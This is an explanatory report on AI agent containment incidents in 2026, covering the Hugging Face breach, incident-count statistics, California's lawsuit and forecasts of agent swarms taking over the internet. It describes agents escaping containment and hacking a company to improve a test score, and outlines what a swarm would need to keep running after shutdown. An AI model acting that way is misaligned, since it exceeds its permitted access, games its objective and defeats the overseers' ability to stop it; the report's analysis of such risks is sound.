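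The number of known incidents can rise even if agents are behaving no worse. In a hypothetical example, a company gives its agents 1 million tasks in a month, an agent breaks out in one task in 100,000, and staff notice a fifth of the cases, so they know of two incidents. A year later, the company gives its agents 5 million tasks in a month and the breakout rate is the same, but better monitoring catches four-fifths of the cases. Staff now know of 40 incidents, twenty times as many.

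The true number of incidents in the example has still risen from 10 to 50 a month. Outsiders whose computers might be targeted next have more reason to worry, even though no individual agent has become more dangerous. To learn whether agents themselves are changing, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and how closely people were watching, but the published counts don't include those figures. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

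The count also depends on what "losing control" means. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the 80 cases as escapes from containment, which could include an agent that reached one forbidden website and stopped. In a stricter sense, the Hugging Face breach was a temporary loss of control. OpenAI failed to limit its agents in July, but it could stop them as soon as it knew what they were doing. The breach lasted as long as it did mainly because nobody was paying enough attention.

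California warns in its complaint that a future incident could threaten any product or service that depends on a computer or an internet connection. This is a forecast by a party to a lawsuit, and it goes well beyond the harm in the cases the state relies on.

### Forecasts of larger incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet could be 6 to 12 months away. In November, Russell raised a related concern about financial markets. Both were extrapolating, and nobody can yet say whether Amodei was right, because the period he gave runs from March to September 2027.

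The Hugging Face breach supports part of Amodei's forecast. Hundreds of agents organised themselves without any person telling them to, shared what they learned, and gained control of a technology company's systems in less than a day. They did this to get a better score on a test. Agents trying to spread as widely as possible might have gone further, and later models are better at hacking.

But the July agents depended on OpenAI's computers to run their models, and the attack faded when many of the agents stopped. A swarm that took over the internet would have to keep running after its developer tried to switch it off. It would need a copy of the model and enough powerful hardware elsewhere, and it would have to stop the hardware's owners from regaining control. It would also have to break into many organisations with different systems and defences, whereas the July agents concentrated on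 one company, Hugging Face, whose servers process files uploaded by strangers. Their success is therefore weak evidence about how soon agents could take over the internet.

Financial markets have safeguards that most of the internet lacks, such as the pause in trading that helped end the Flash Crash. These safeguards would limit the damage from agents that traded badly, but they would be less useful against agents that broke into a bank's or an exchange's systems, because the safeguards are software that a capable intruder might alter.

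The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, before these incidents. It judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was. The July incidents are consistent with the report's judgement of capabilities, because people regained control within days. But they show that five months after the report appeared, agents could coordinate a large attack by themselves, and that the company running them was slow to notice.
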